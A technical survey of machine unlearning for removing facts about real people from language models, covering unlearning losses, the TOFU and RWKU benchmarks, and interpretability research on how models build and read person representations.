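# Internal representations of known people as targets for removal from language models

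## What it means to remove a person from a model

Large language models learn facts about real people from public text, and some of those people do not want chatbots to repeat them. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an ordinary case in which a model can answer questions about a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article. The exact remedy would be to delete the article and retrain the model from scratch. This costs far too much for a large model, and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adds that outside auditors cannot access proprietary training data.

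Machine unlearning takes less compute than retraining a model without the unwanted data. Engineers adjust the finished model so that it behaves as closely as possible to one that never saw that data. They use a forget set of what to remove and a retain set of what to keep. Separating the two is harder for a person than for a document, because facts about one person overlap with facts about others. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses the novelist Stephen King as an example. After King is removed, the model should be unable to name the author of *The Shining* but still able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

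Most methods use output-level unlearning, which trains on the model's answers without specifying what should change inside it. Representation-level unlearning targets the model's internal activity or the weights that produce it. If information about a person comes together in one place in the model whenever the name appears, changing that place should remove all of that information at once, however the question is worded. Experiments are needed to test whether this works.

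### Inside a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Each layer of the model then adds to this vector in turn. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

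Each layer adds to the stream in two ways. Attention heads move information between tokens: a head gives every token up to the current one a weight, takes the weighted sum of their vectors, passes it through a fixed matrix and adds the result at the current token. The MLP layer handles each token's vector $x$ separately. It consists of many neurons, and its output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_u n_u\, w^{\text{out}}_u, \qquad n_u = g(x\cdot w^{\text{in}}_u),$$

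where $g$ is a simple non-linear function. Neuron $u$ becomes active when $x$ matches its input pattern $w^{\text{in}}_u$, and it then adds its output vector $w^{\text{out}}_u$ to the stream. That resembles looking up a key and getting back a value, which is one reason researchers suspect that MLP layers hold much of a model's factual knowledge. The vector at the last token of a person's name, after early layers have added facts to it, is the person representation.

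Single neurons are often hard to interpret, since many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations in more readable units. For an activation vector $z$ it computes

$$h(z)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big((z-b_{\text{dec}})W_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{SAE}(z)=h(z)\,W_{\text{dec}}+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

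The first formula is the encoder. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and $h(z)$ lists how active each feature is. The second is the decoder, which rebuilds $z$ as a sum of feature directions, the rows of $W_{\text{dec}}$. There are more features than $z$ has dimensions, and training penalises poor reconstruction and too much feature activity, so only a few features are active at a time. The reconstruction is never exact. Ferrando and colleagues cite a measurement in which it missed 1 to 15 percent of the variance, so a fact in the missing part could survive the removal of every feature that seems to encode it.

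Two basic experiments show what a part of the model does. In an ablation, the researcher switches the part off by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many prompts, then checks how the answer changes. In activation patching, the researcher copies the part's activity from one run into another. For example, one prompt might ask where Isaac Newton was born and another where Marie Curie was born. If copying one vector from the Curie run into the Newton run changes the answer from England to Poland, that vector contained the birthplace or information from which later layers can compute it.

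Both experiments can give misleading results. Setting a component's output to zero may put the model in a state it never reaches on ordinary text. Later components also sometimes compensate for a missing part, an effect that Ferrando and colleagues call self-repair. Self-repair is also a problem for removal itself, because switching off one component may not delete a person if later components compensate for it.

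### Training on the answers

The output-level methods are easiest to follow with one example question. TOFU has a question about which genre Carmen Montenegro, an invented author, mostly writes in. The answer is historical fiction. Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer, and $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model gives that answer.

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. It minimises

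$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big],$$

which pushes the probability of "historical fiction" down. The trouble is that the loss has no floor. Once the answer has become very unlikely, the method goes on pushing just as hard, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that the model soon produces gibberish on everything. They call this catastrophic collapse.

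Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), compares the current model with a frozen copy of the original, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Let $r=\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ be the answer's present probability as a fraction of its original one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log(1+r^{\beta})\big],$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses.

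The NPO gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight, $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start the two models agree, so the weight is 1. With $\beta=1$, the weight is about 0.18 by the time "historical fiction" has fallen to a tenth of its original probability ($r=0.1$), and it keeps shrinking as the probability falls further. In a simplified logistic regression setting, Zhang and colleagues prove that the parameters' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

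Refusal training takes a different line and teaches a replacement answer. Maini and colleagues pair each forget question with one of a hundred versions of "I don't know" and minimise

$$L_{\text{idk}}=L(S_R)+L(S_F^{\text{idk}}),$$

where $L$ is the usual training loss, $S_R$ the retain set and $S_F^{\text{idk}}$ the forget questions with their new answers. The side effect is predictable enough: Zhang and colleagues saw such models plead ignorance on commonsense questions too.

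None of these losses is defined on the residual stream. They reward a model that merely declines to give a fact as much as one that has lost it. An activation-based loss does at least specify an internal change. The one in RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), for example, pushes the model's activations on forget data in a random direction.

### Invented authors and famous people

Two benchmarks supply much of the evidence on forgetting people. TOFU consists of 200 authors invented by GPT-4, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers first fine-tune a model on all of them (a short extra round of training), then try to remove 2, 10 or 20. Because the authors appear nowhere else, it takes little compute to train a second model on only the remaining authors and use it as the ideal. The forget-quality score is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the two models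 on the forgotten questions. A score above 0.05 means the test cannot distinguish them. In the original experiments, no baseline reached that level while keeping the model usable. NPO with an added retain loss later did both, even when forgetting 20 authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed of the field.

RWKU uses 200 real, famous people whom models have already learned about in pretraining, the first phase of training on general text. It supplies only each person's name and a brief description, with no forget or retain text, so the model itself writes the passages that the unlearning method trains on. The benchmark has 13,131 questions about the targets and 11,379 about their neighbours, meaning closely related people and things. The target questions include fill-in-the-blank sentences from Wikipedia, plain questions, and nine kinds of attack,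 such as using an alias, asking in French, German or Spanish, and describing the person so that the name is the answer.

Jin and colleagues tested several removal methods on Llama 3 8B, removing one person at a time, for 100 people. The scores measure how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones. A good method gives low scores on the target and high scores on the neighbours.

| Method | Target: fill-in-the-blank | Target: plain questions | Target: attacks | Target: all | Neighbours: all |
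|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 41.9 | 79.0 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 26.2 | 72.6 |
| Training towards false facts (DPO) | 46.3 | 38.5 | 41.6 | 41.9 | 55.2 |
| Refusal training | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 33.1 | 67.4 |
| Instruction in the prompt only | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 12.8 | 55.7 |

Jin and colleagues also tried updating only four consecutive layers at a time. Updating early layers removed more information about the target without affecting information about the target's neighbours. This is a first hint that location matters, though they offer two possible explanations. Early layers may store more facts, or the training may simply scramble the meaning of the name.

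### Why a freshly taught person may be easier to remove

A model learns about a TOFU author from a few passes over twenty questions and answers, but it learns about a famous person from many documents mixed in with the rest of its training data. There is good reason to think this difference matters for removal.

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compared the two cases directly in models that take images as well as text. They applied NPO with identical settings to real faces the model already knew and to synthetic identities they had just taught it. Performance on the synthetic identities collapsed within the first pass over the data, while knowledge of the real ones faded much more slowly. They also give a theoretical argument. To undo fine-tuning at no cost to older knowledge, one can go back to the weights from before it. For pretrained knowledge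 no such weights exist, and under their assumptions the loss of other knowledge is at least

$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}>0,$$

where $\gamma$ is how far the target's score has to fall and the other symbols are constants. The first half of the argument applies less neatly to TOFU, since going back to the old weights would wipe out the authors in the retain set as well.

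Borisiuk (2026), in *Anatomy of Unlearning*, found a similar split with facts from Wikidata. Fine-tuning a model on the data to be forgotten before unlearning made forgetting smoother and preserved 10 to 50 percent more of the model's other knowledge, while unlearning the pretrained model directly was unstable. Because these facts are real, the difference seems to come from the recent fine-tuning rather than from whether the person is fictional.

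Fresh facts are not easier for every method. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, ran gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B and measured how well it still answered questions about facts it was meant to keep. The score was 0.00 after unlearning pretrained facts and 0.69 after unlearning fine-tuned ones. AlphaEdit, which edits chosen weights directly, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.69 for pretrained facts and 0.25 for fine-tuned ones. The comparison is rough because the two datasets differ in content as well as in origin (general knowledge against made-up contracts). Still, a ranking of methods on TOFU may not hold for real people.

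What the fine-tuned benchmarks measure is also in doubt. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, points out that a fine-tuned model may lose its new facts through ordinary forgetting, which any further training can cause, and the loss is then wrongly credited to the unlearning method. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) reports that in one benchmark for image models, the identities of the invented people have only negligible or scattered internal effects even before unlearning. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) shows that facts taught in several paraphrases are easier to unlearn later.

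RWKU avoids these problems, but the people it targets are famous. Maini and colleagues doubt that forgetting a president or a pop star means much, and they expect removal requests to come from people who appear only a few times in the training data. Neither benchmark includes real, obscure people whom the model learned about in pretraining.

### Four tests of cleaner forgetting

One method forgets a person more cleanly than another if it removes more knowledge of the target while doing equal damage to other knowledge. In the RWKU results, gradient ascent and training towards false facts both bring the target score to 41.9, but the neighbour score is 79.0 after gradient ascent and 55.2 after training towards false facts, so gradient ascent is cleaner. NPO forgets more than gradient ascent but also does more damage, so we can't tell from those two rows alone which is better. The comparison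 also depends on which other knowledge is tested. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) grades other knowledge by its distance from the target. For a model that must forget the Challenger disaster, the questions range from other facts about that shuttle, through the Columbia disaster, to unrelated accidents.

The second test is whether the removal holds up when the model is asked in other ways. Refusal training lowers the score on RWKU's plain questions from 76.4 to 13.4, but on fill-in-the-blank sentences about the same people it lowers the score only from 85.9 to 72.7. The model has learned to decline a certain kind of question but can still complete the sentence. Using aliases, descriptions, foreign languages and photographs extends the same test.

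Resistance to relearning is harder to achieve. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) count a fact as removed only if the weights after unlearning do not depend on what the fact was. To approximate this test, they unlearned a set of independent facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and asked about the remaining fifth. The model could not infer those answers from the retraining data, so any it recovered were still in the weights. For pretrained facts, retraining brought back at least 88 percent of the original accuracy with every method they tried, including RMU, as long as unlearning had done little damage to the model's other abilities. They also ran the test on invented people's birthdays, taught by fine-tuning, and concluded that using such facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is.

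Related attacks differ in the data the attacker has. *RepSelect* (2026) unlearns ten RWKU celebrities together, then retrains the model on a random half of the passages about them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that fine-tuning on harmless data can bring back forgotten content even when the data does not contain it.

Finally, cleaner forgetting should leave little trace inside the model. Answers alone cannot establish this. The method with the lowest target score in the RWKU table, 12.8 in the last row, is an instruction in the prompt to behave as if the person were unknown, and it changes no weights. To look for traces, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact from the activations, or examine the person representation with patching and SAEs. A successful probe shows that the information is present, though not that the model uses it. An unsuccessful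 probe does not prove that the information is gone. Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly on RMU models, even though jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, still extract the supposedly missing knowledge.

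## How a model turns a name into a representation of a person

To look for traces of a person inside a model, researchers first need to know where facts about that person appear. Take the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which many models complete with "basketball". Many other people are named Michael or Jordan, so the model has to combine the two names before it can retrieve facts about him. It does this at the last token of the name, within the first few layers. The vector there then comes to contain a good deal of information about Jordan, most of it unrelated to which sport he plays.

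### Joining the tokens of a name

Attention carries information only forwards through the text, so the last token of a name is the first place where the model can combine information from the whole name.

A model has to combine several tokens to represent nearly every full name and many single names. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) compared 12 tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, and found only 4,052 names that all 12 keep as a single token. Even after adjusting for frequency and length, names associated with Black Americans had less than half the odds of being a single token compared with names associated with white Americans.

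A model takes several layers to combine the tokens of a name into a representation of a person. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) gives the example of "Diana, Princess of Wales". In layers 1 and 2, the vector at the last token, "Wales", corresponds to a country in the United Kingdom. By layer 4 it corresponds to a royal title, by layer 5 to the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and at layer 6 to Diana.

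Even a full name can be ambiguous, because two people may share it. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) measured how well five models separate things with the same name, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In Llama 2 7B the score rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.87 at layer 8. For example, the country Georgia and the US state Georgia start out mixed together but are clearly separated by layer 8. The separation depends on context, so Sakata and colleagues fed each sentence to the model twice and used the second copy, where the name's last token can draw on the whole sentence. A removal method that works on the vector could therefore, in principle, target one Michael Jordan and spare another.

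### Which words the vector points to

Much of the evidence that facts gather at this token comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers), with about 1,200 short factual prompts for each. They kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. The prompts' subjects include companies and products as well as people.

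Geva and colleagues first checked which tokens the answer depends on. An attention head computes its weights from scores, and setting one score to minus infinity makes that weight zero, so nothing can pass directly between the two tokens in that layer. They used this to stop the final position from attending to the subject's tokens across nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. When they did this in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60 percent. Part of that fall is unrelated to names, because these models depend heavily on the first token of any prompt. When they left attention to the first token unblocked, the largest fall was about 40 percent.

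The last token of the subject matters most. In GPT-2, blocking all the subject's tokens except the last usually left the answer intact, while blocking the last one typically cut the answer's probability by 50 to 100 percent.

To find out what the vector at this token contains, they used vocabulary projection, which applies the model's final conversion into next-token probabilities to a vector $x$ from a middle layer:

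$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(Ex),$$

where each row of the matrix $E$ is the vector for one token in the vocabulary. Tokens whose vectors line up with $x$ come out on top. For the American football player Joe Montana, the top tokens at layer 22 of GPT-J include "football", "NFL", "quarterback", "retired" and "Award". For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the list at layer 25 of GPT-2 is mostly scraps such as "Jr", "Sr" and "era". By layer 35 it has "hockey", "NHL" and the names of several teams.

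The attributes rate turns such lists into a number. For each subject $s$, Geva and colleagues retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs that mention the subject and collected the less common words into a set $A_s$, which had about 1,150 tokens on average for GPT-2. If $T$ is the set of the 50 top tokens in the projection, then

$$\text{attributes rate}=\frac{|T\cap A_s|}{|T|}.$$

Suppose 24 of the top 50 tokens for Michael Jordan are in his set, including "NBA" and "Chicago". The rate is then 24/50, or 48 percent.

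At the last token of the subject, the rate climbs through the layers to nearly 50 percent in both models, well above the rate at the other positions tested. Before any layer has acted, the average of the subject's initial token vectors gives a rate of only 4.1 percent in GPT-2 and 11.5 percent in GPT-J. The best single token gives a higher rate (19.3 and 28.6 percent), presumably because some surnames are distinctive enough on their own.

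Geva and colleagues then tested which part of the model adds the attributes. They set the outputs of either the MLP layers or the attention layers to zero at the last token of the subject, ten layers at a time, and measured the rate again at layer 40 of GPT-2. Cancelling the early MLP layers lowered the rate by about 88 percent, while cancelling attention lowered it by less than 30 percent. So enrichment in GPT-2 happens mainly in the early MLP layers. Individual neurons in those layers often add words related to a whole topic. One that is strongly active for the composer Leonard Bernstein promotes "violin", "opera", "piano" and "orchestra", which would suit many other composers equally well.

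The attributes rate is a rough measure that counts words associated with a person, whether or not they are true of that person. The top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, include "Jakarta" but also "Bangkok" and "Thailand". Vocabulary projection also detects only information that aligns with single tokens, and Geva and colleagues call it an approximation, especially in early layers. The vector might contain a fact in a form that later layers can use well before a matching word appears among the top tokens.

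### Athletes and their sports

A better way to test that possibility is to look directly for one attribute. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts on how a small model, Pythia 2.8B, recalls which sport an athlete plays. It was the smallest model they found that could do the task well for many athletes. Their dataset has 1,500 people who play baseball, basketball or American football, and the model gives the correct sport more than 50 percent probability for each of them. The researchers began each prompt with one example (Tiger Woods and golf) and then asked about the athlete.

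In the first of two stages, attention layers 0 and 1 bring information about the earlier tokens of the name to the last one. For two-token names such as "Michael Jordan", the team could replace this whole stage with the sum of two vectors, one for "Michael" as a first name and one for "Jordan" as a surname, and the model still did reasonably well. Removing either of these attention layers ruined the model's performance, but replacing the output of every later attention layer with its average hardly affected the model's ability to identify the person's sport.

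In the second stage, MLP layers 2 to 6 turn the joined name into a vector that encodes the sport. The team showed this with a linear classifier, which scores each sport by a weighted sum of the vector's entries and picks the highest. They built the classifier from weights already in the model, those of one extraction head and the output vectors for the three sports, instead of training it. It was right for about 90 percent of the athletes at layer 6 and 98 percent at layer 16.

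Accuracy dropped only a little when the prompt contained just the athlete's name, with no example or question. The classifier still got 85 percent at layer 6 when the later attention layers were also averaged out, so the model had looked up the sport without being asked for it.

The dataset somewhat overstates the model's knowledge. If the model has no information about a thousand athletes and picks among three sports at random, it will be right for about 333 of them, and those athletes could enter the dataset as known. The 50 percent threshold reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

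### Why the lookup resists explanation

The Google DeepMind team also wanted to know how the MLP layers find the sport, neuron by neuron, and they say that they mostly failed. It helps to see first why the task is hard for the model. After the first stage, the vector $v$ for a two-token name is roughly a sum of two parts. For any linear readout $w$, this means that

$$w\cdot v(\text{Michael Jordan})+w\cdot v(\text{Tim Duncan})=w\cdot v(\text{Michael Duncan})+w\cdot v(\text{Tim Jordan}).$$

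Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan are both basketball players. If a model scores names for basketball using only linear steps and both get a high score, then at least one of the mixed-up names, Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, must get a high score too. The model needs a non-linear step to avoid this.

The simplest such step uses a neuron that is active only when both tokens are present. If "Michael" and "Jordan" each count as 1 when present and 0 when absent, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{Michael}+\text{Jordan}-1)$ is 1 for the full name and 0 for either name alone. Neurons of this kind, each shared among several athletes, could add everything the model knows about a person in a single step, which would be ideal for removal.

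Two experiments count against it. In the first, the team found nine facts the model knows about Michael Jordan and switched off each neuron in layers 2 to 6, one at a time, at the token "Jordan". If the same neurons recognised the name for every fact, a neuron that mattered for one fact should have mattered for the others. The correlations between the neurons' effects on different facts were very low, except for one pair of facts whose answers are both years, his draft year and an Olympic year.

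The second experiment measured how much of the combining each neuron does by itself. For a quantity $f$ inside the model, the team computed

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan})-f(\text{Keith Jordan})-f(\text{Michael Smith})+f(\text{Keith Smith}),$$

averaged over many alternative names. This is zero if the two halves of the name simply add up, and positive if $f$ responds to the combination. Among neurons that directly affect the sport, typically only about 23 percent of this combined response arose in the neuron itself. The rest was already in its input, so earlier layers had done much of the work.

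The team's other hypothesis was that the first few MLP layers scramble each name into a distinct vector, which later layers look up. The pure form of this hypothesis fails too. If it were true, a classifier would find no trace of the sport in the scrambling layers, but accuracy improves fairly smoothly across layers. Known names also produce larger MLP outputs than unknown ones, even in the earliest layers, where pure scrambling would treat them alike. The team thinks a looser version may still be partly true but finds it very hard to test.

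One neuron in layer 5 is more active for baseball players than for other athletes. Switching it off raised the model's average error (its loss) on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. However, the neuron responds to baseball players in general, and also to unrelated text such as the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links". Researchers have since looked for entity cells, which are single neurons that respond to one person.

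There may be no simple explanation of how a model turns a name into a representation of a person. Nothing about the name Tim Duncan suggests basketball, so the model has to memorise the connection, and training does not push the model to arrange thousands of such connections in a way that people can understand.

### One vector, many facts

These results suggest the person representation as a target for removal, even without an account of the neurons. When a question comes after the name, as in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the vector at "Jordan" cannot depend on the question, because each token's vector depends only on that token and those before it. The model therefore has the same vector at "Jordan" whether the question is about his sport, his team or his birthplace. Changing the person representation would take effect before a question selects a fact, so it could affect even facts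 the engineer didn't list.

The facts about Jordan come together in a single vector at one token, but they come from neurons in several layers, and largely different neurons matter for different facts. Some of those neurons also contribute to facts about other people. An engineer can overwrite the vector while the model runs, but this leaves the weights unchanged, so someone with access to them could undo it. The argument for a clean target is weakest when the facts must be removed from the weights, because that means changing several layers without damaging what the model knows about other people.

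### A second route to the same fact

GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia are old and small, but newer models broadly work the same way. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes gathering subject information at the last token as part of the standard account. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found that early MLP and attention layers process the subject's tokens in every language model it tested.

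Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) report the most detailed check in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They tested two models, each on 2,000 prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". First they froze the vectors at the subject's tokens after a given layer, so that later layers could not change them, and found the earliest layer at which the model still answered "German". Then they looked for a small set of layers that was enough to produce that answer. At every layer outside the set, they fed in vectors from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the layers outside the set.

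| Average, or share of facts | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer after which the subject needs no more processing | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Steps on the main route, counting the initial vector | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Facts with a second route | 80% | 83% |
| Layer at which the second route ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Facts lost when another subject's vectors replace the finished ones | 99.5% | 99.4% |
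| Facts that the finished vectors cannot produce alone | 44.5% | 56.1% |

The first row supports the older work, since the facts are ready early. The fifth row is encouraging for removal, because replacing the finished vectors almost always destroys the answer. The other rows are less encouraging. For most facts, a second set of layers, usually deeper, can produce the same answer when the first is unavailable, so an edit that blocks only the main route might leave the fact retrievable. Hochman and colleagues do not know whether models normally use these second routes or whether they are leftovers from training. For about half of the facts, the finished vectors are also not enough, because later tokens draw on what the subject's tokens contained a few layers earlier. The person representation is therefore better thought of as a short series of vectors than as a single vector.

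The roles of MLP and attention layers also vary between models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the cancelling experiment on 17 models, with 100 facts for each. They changed the attributes rate to count words of similar meaning as well as exact matches. Early MLP layers mattered most in most GPT models and in Llama 3.1 8B. In most Qwen 2.5 models, cancelling early attention also caused a large drop, and Choe and colleagues conclude that these models store many facts in attention layers. That conclusion seems too strong, because early attention also joins the tokens of the name, so cancelling it could prevent the lookup even if the facts were in the MLP layers. Another of their tests also gives reason to doubt the conclusion. When they corrupted the most influential layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the effect they were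 measuring fell by 84 percent for MLP layers and by only 8 percent for attention layers.

### Less famous people and longer prompts

Nearly all of these experiments use single-sentence prompts about facts the model already gets right, which favours well-known subjects. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) gives a reason to expect less clear results for lesser-known ones. It tests whether a full name can be regenerated from the vector at its last token alone. This worked for up to 65 percent of names in the best models, against 9 percent for random three-token sequences. A name's frequency in training text mattered more than its length in tokens. For a rare name, the vector at the last token often does not encode the whole name, and the model retrieves the rest from the earlier tokens when needed.

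Averaging the vectors of all the tokens in a name made the name easier to recover but made it harder to get from a landmark to its country, so the last token seems to be the better place to look for facts. However, the evidence that a single vector holds everything about a person is weakest for the people most likely to request removal.

Some recent models have a separate memory that could also hold information about people. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* proposes one called Engram, so that early layers would not have to assemble familiar phrases. Engram converts the last few tokens into addresses in a large table, fetches the vectors stored there and adds them to the residual stream. A gate reduces their contribution when they do not fit the context. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has such memories in two of its layers, and in the original design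 the gates tend to open on names of several tokens. In such a model, the table might take over some of what early MLP layers do for a person, and an engineer could delete its entries directly. Different phrases can share an address, though, so deleting an entry could also affect unrelated text. None of the enrichment experiments above used a model with this kind of memory.

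## How attention heads read facts out of that representation

The person representation for Michael Jordan contains information about basketball, Chicago and much else, but completing the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" requires only one of these facts. The model also has to produce the answer at the token "of", so attention heads must carry information there from "Jordan". Researchers have given different accounts of how selective these heads are, which affects whether they would make a good target for removal.

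### The relation arrives before the fact

In the prompt about Jordan, "plays the sport of" expresses the relation, which is the kind of fact requested. Geva and colleagues also blocked attention from the final position to the words outside the subject, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 35 to 45 percent in GPT-2 and GPT-J. These words mattered in earlier layers than the subject did, so the final position receives the relation before information about the subject.

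This order would allow a head to be selective. A head's attention to the name depends on the score

$$\frac{(W_Q\,x_{\text{final}})\cdot(W_K\,x_{\text{name}})}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are fixed matrices and $d$ is a constant. Once $x_{\text{final}}$ contains the relation, a head that handles sports could attend to the name only when the question is about sport.

To check whether the answer itself moves at this point, Geva and colleagues took the vector $a^{\ell}$ that attention layer $\ell$ adds at the final position and projected it onto the vocabulary. They counted an extraction event whenever its top token matched the model's final prediction:

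$$\arg\max(E a^{\ell})=\arg\max(p_{\text{final}}).$$

At least one attention layer produced an extraction event for 68.2 percent of prompts in GPT-2 and 76.7 percent in GPT-J. The average was about two layers per prompt. These were mostly upper layers, the same ones where blocking attention to the subject does the most harm. MLP layers at the final position produced extraction events for fewer prompts, 31.3 percent in GPT-2 and 41 percent in GPT-J.

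| Tokens hidden from the final position | Prompts with an extraction event, GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Last token of the subject | 37.7% | 41.1% |
| All tokens of the subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| All tokens outside the subject | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| All except the subject's last token and the final token itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |

Hiding the subject more than halves the rate but doesn't bring it to zero. Other tokens may already carry information about the subject, and the model can sometimes predict the answer from the question alone.

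The attention layers do more than pass on whatever is most prominent in the subject's vector. When that vector was projected onto the vocabulary before extraction, the correct answer had an average rank of 999.5 among about 50,000 tokens. A head may be able to read information that this projection misses, so the rank doesn't show that the vector encodes the fact weakly.

Extraction also depends on enrichment. When Geva and colleagues gave the attention layers the subject's vectors from much earlier layers, the extraction rate fell by up to 50 percent. Doing the same with the other tokens' vectors had a weaker effect.

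However, some of the knowledge is in the heads themselves. For a head with the fixed matrix $W$, the product $E W E^{\top}$ shows which words the head promotes for each token in the vocabulary. In 30.2 percent of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, at least one head linked a piece of the subject's name directly to the answer. One head links "ito", the end of the surname of the baseball player Barry Zito, to "pitcher". Another links "van" to "Amsterdam", which helps the model produce the city where the Dutch theologian Philippus van Limborch worked. A model could therefore still give that city after all its information about van Limborch had been removed, and a test of forgetting might count the answer as a sign that the information remained.

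### Adding up partial evidence

Geva and colleagues measured whole attention layers, each of which adds together the outputs of many heads. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, looked at the heads separately. They studied Pythia 2.8B on 106 prompts covering ten relations and split each head's effect by token. If a head gives token $j$ the weight $\alpha_j$, then that token's contribution to the vocabulary scores, ignoring a normalisation step, is

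$$\alpha_j\,E W x_j.$$

An attention head is a subject head if more than ten times as much of its support for the correct answer comes from the name as from the relation words. Relation heads have the opposite ratio, and mixed heads fall in between.

Subject heads promote much the same attributes regardless of the question. When the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from, a subject head still promotes "basketball". Another subject head, which usually promotes countries, promotes "Jordan" and "Nile" when it reads Jordan's vector, apparently because his surname is also the name of a country.

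Relation heads instead promote many sports at once, whoever the athlete is. Chughtai and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top five relation heads with outputs from prompts about other athletes, and performance did not fall on average. MLP layers at the final position also promote whole categories. For the question about Jordan's sport, the tokens they promote most include squash and skiing.

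One mixed head, for example, adds 0.40 to the score of "basketball" and 0.35 to "football" based on Jordan's name. It adds another 1.08 to "games" and 1.03 to "basketball" based on the words of the relation. In total, "basketball" gets 1.43 and "games" gets 1.35, so the correct answer ranks higher, although the relation alone would have put "games" first. The whole model similarly combines evidence from many parts. Subject heads supplied 18 percent of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24 percent, mixed heads 27 percent and MLP layers 30 percent. These figures leave out several components that lower the score.

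Chughtai and colleagues then removed each part's direct contribution to the output and measured how much the model's loss increased. These are the results for the four relations that concern people:

| Relation | Subject heads removed | Relation heads removed | Mixed heads removed | MLP layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the sport of | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| Plays in the league called | +170% | +97% | +186% | +105% |
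| Is a professor at the university of | +128% | +503% | +79% | +714% |
| Is from the country of | +197% | +235% | +101% | +256% |

Removing the subject heads nearly triples the loss for nationality but makes little difference for sport. An engineer would therefore need to target different parts of the model to remove different facts about the same person.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads whose attention to the name depended on the relation in an interpretable way, all of them for countries. But *InversionView* (2024) points out that a layer's summed output can rank the right answer first even if no single head selected it. In its examples, heads that attend to the subject usually move the subject's main attribute. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows that combining heads can be enough in principle,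 by constructing a one-layer model in which one head promotes every attribute of the requested type and another filters out those that do not belong to the subject.

There is some evidence for the same division in newer models. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* trained small classifiers to tell which of five relations a sentence expresses, using the outputs of individual heads in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. Accuracy was about 90 percent with the heads' full outputs and about 65 percent with the part they read from the subject's last token. Guessing would give 20 percent, so what the heads read from that token varies with the relation. This could be because the heads read selectively or because different relations involve different kinds of subject.

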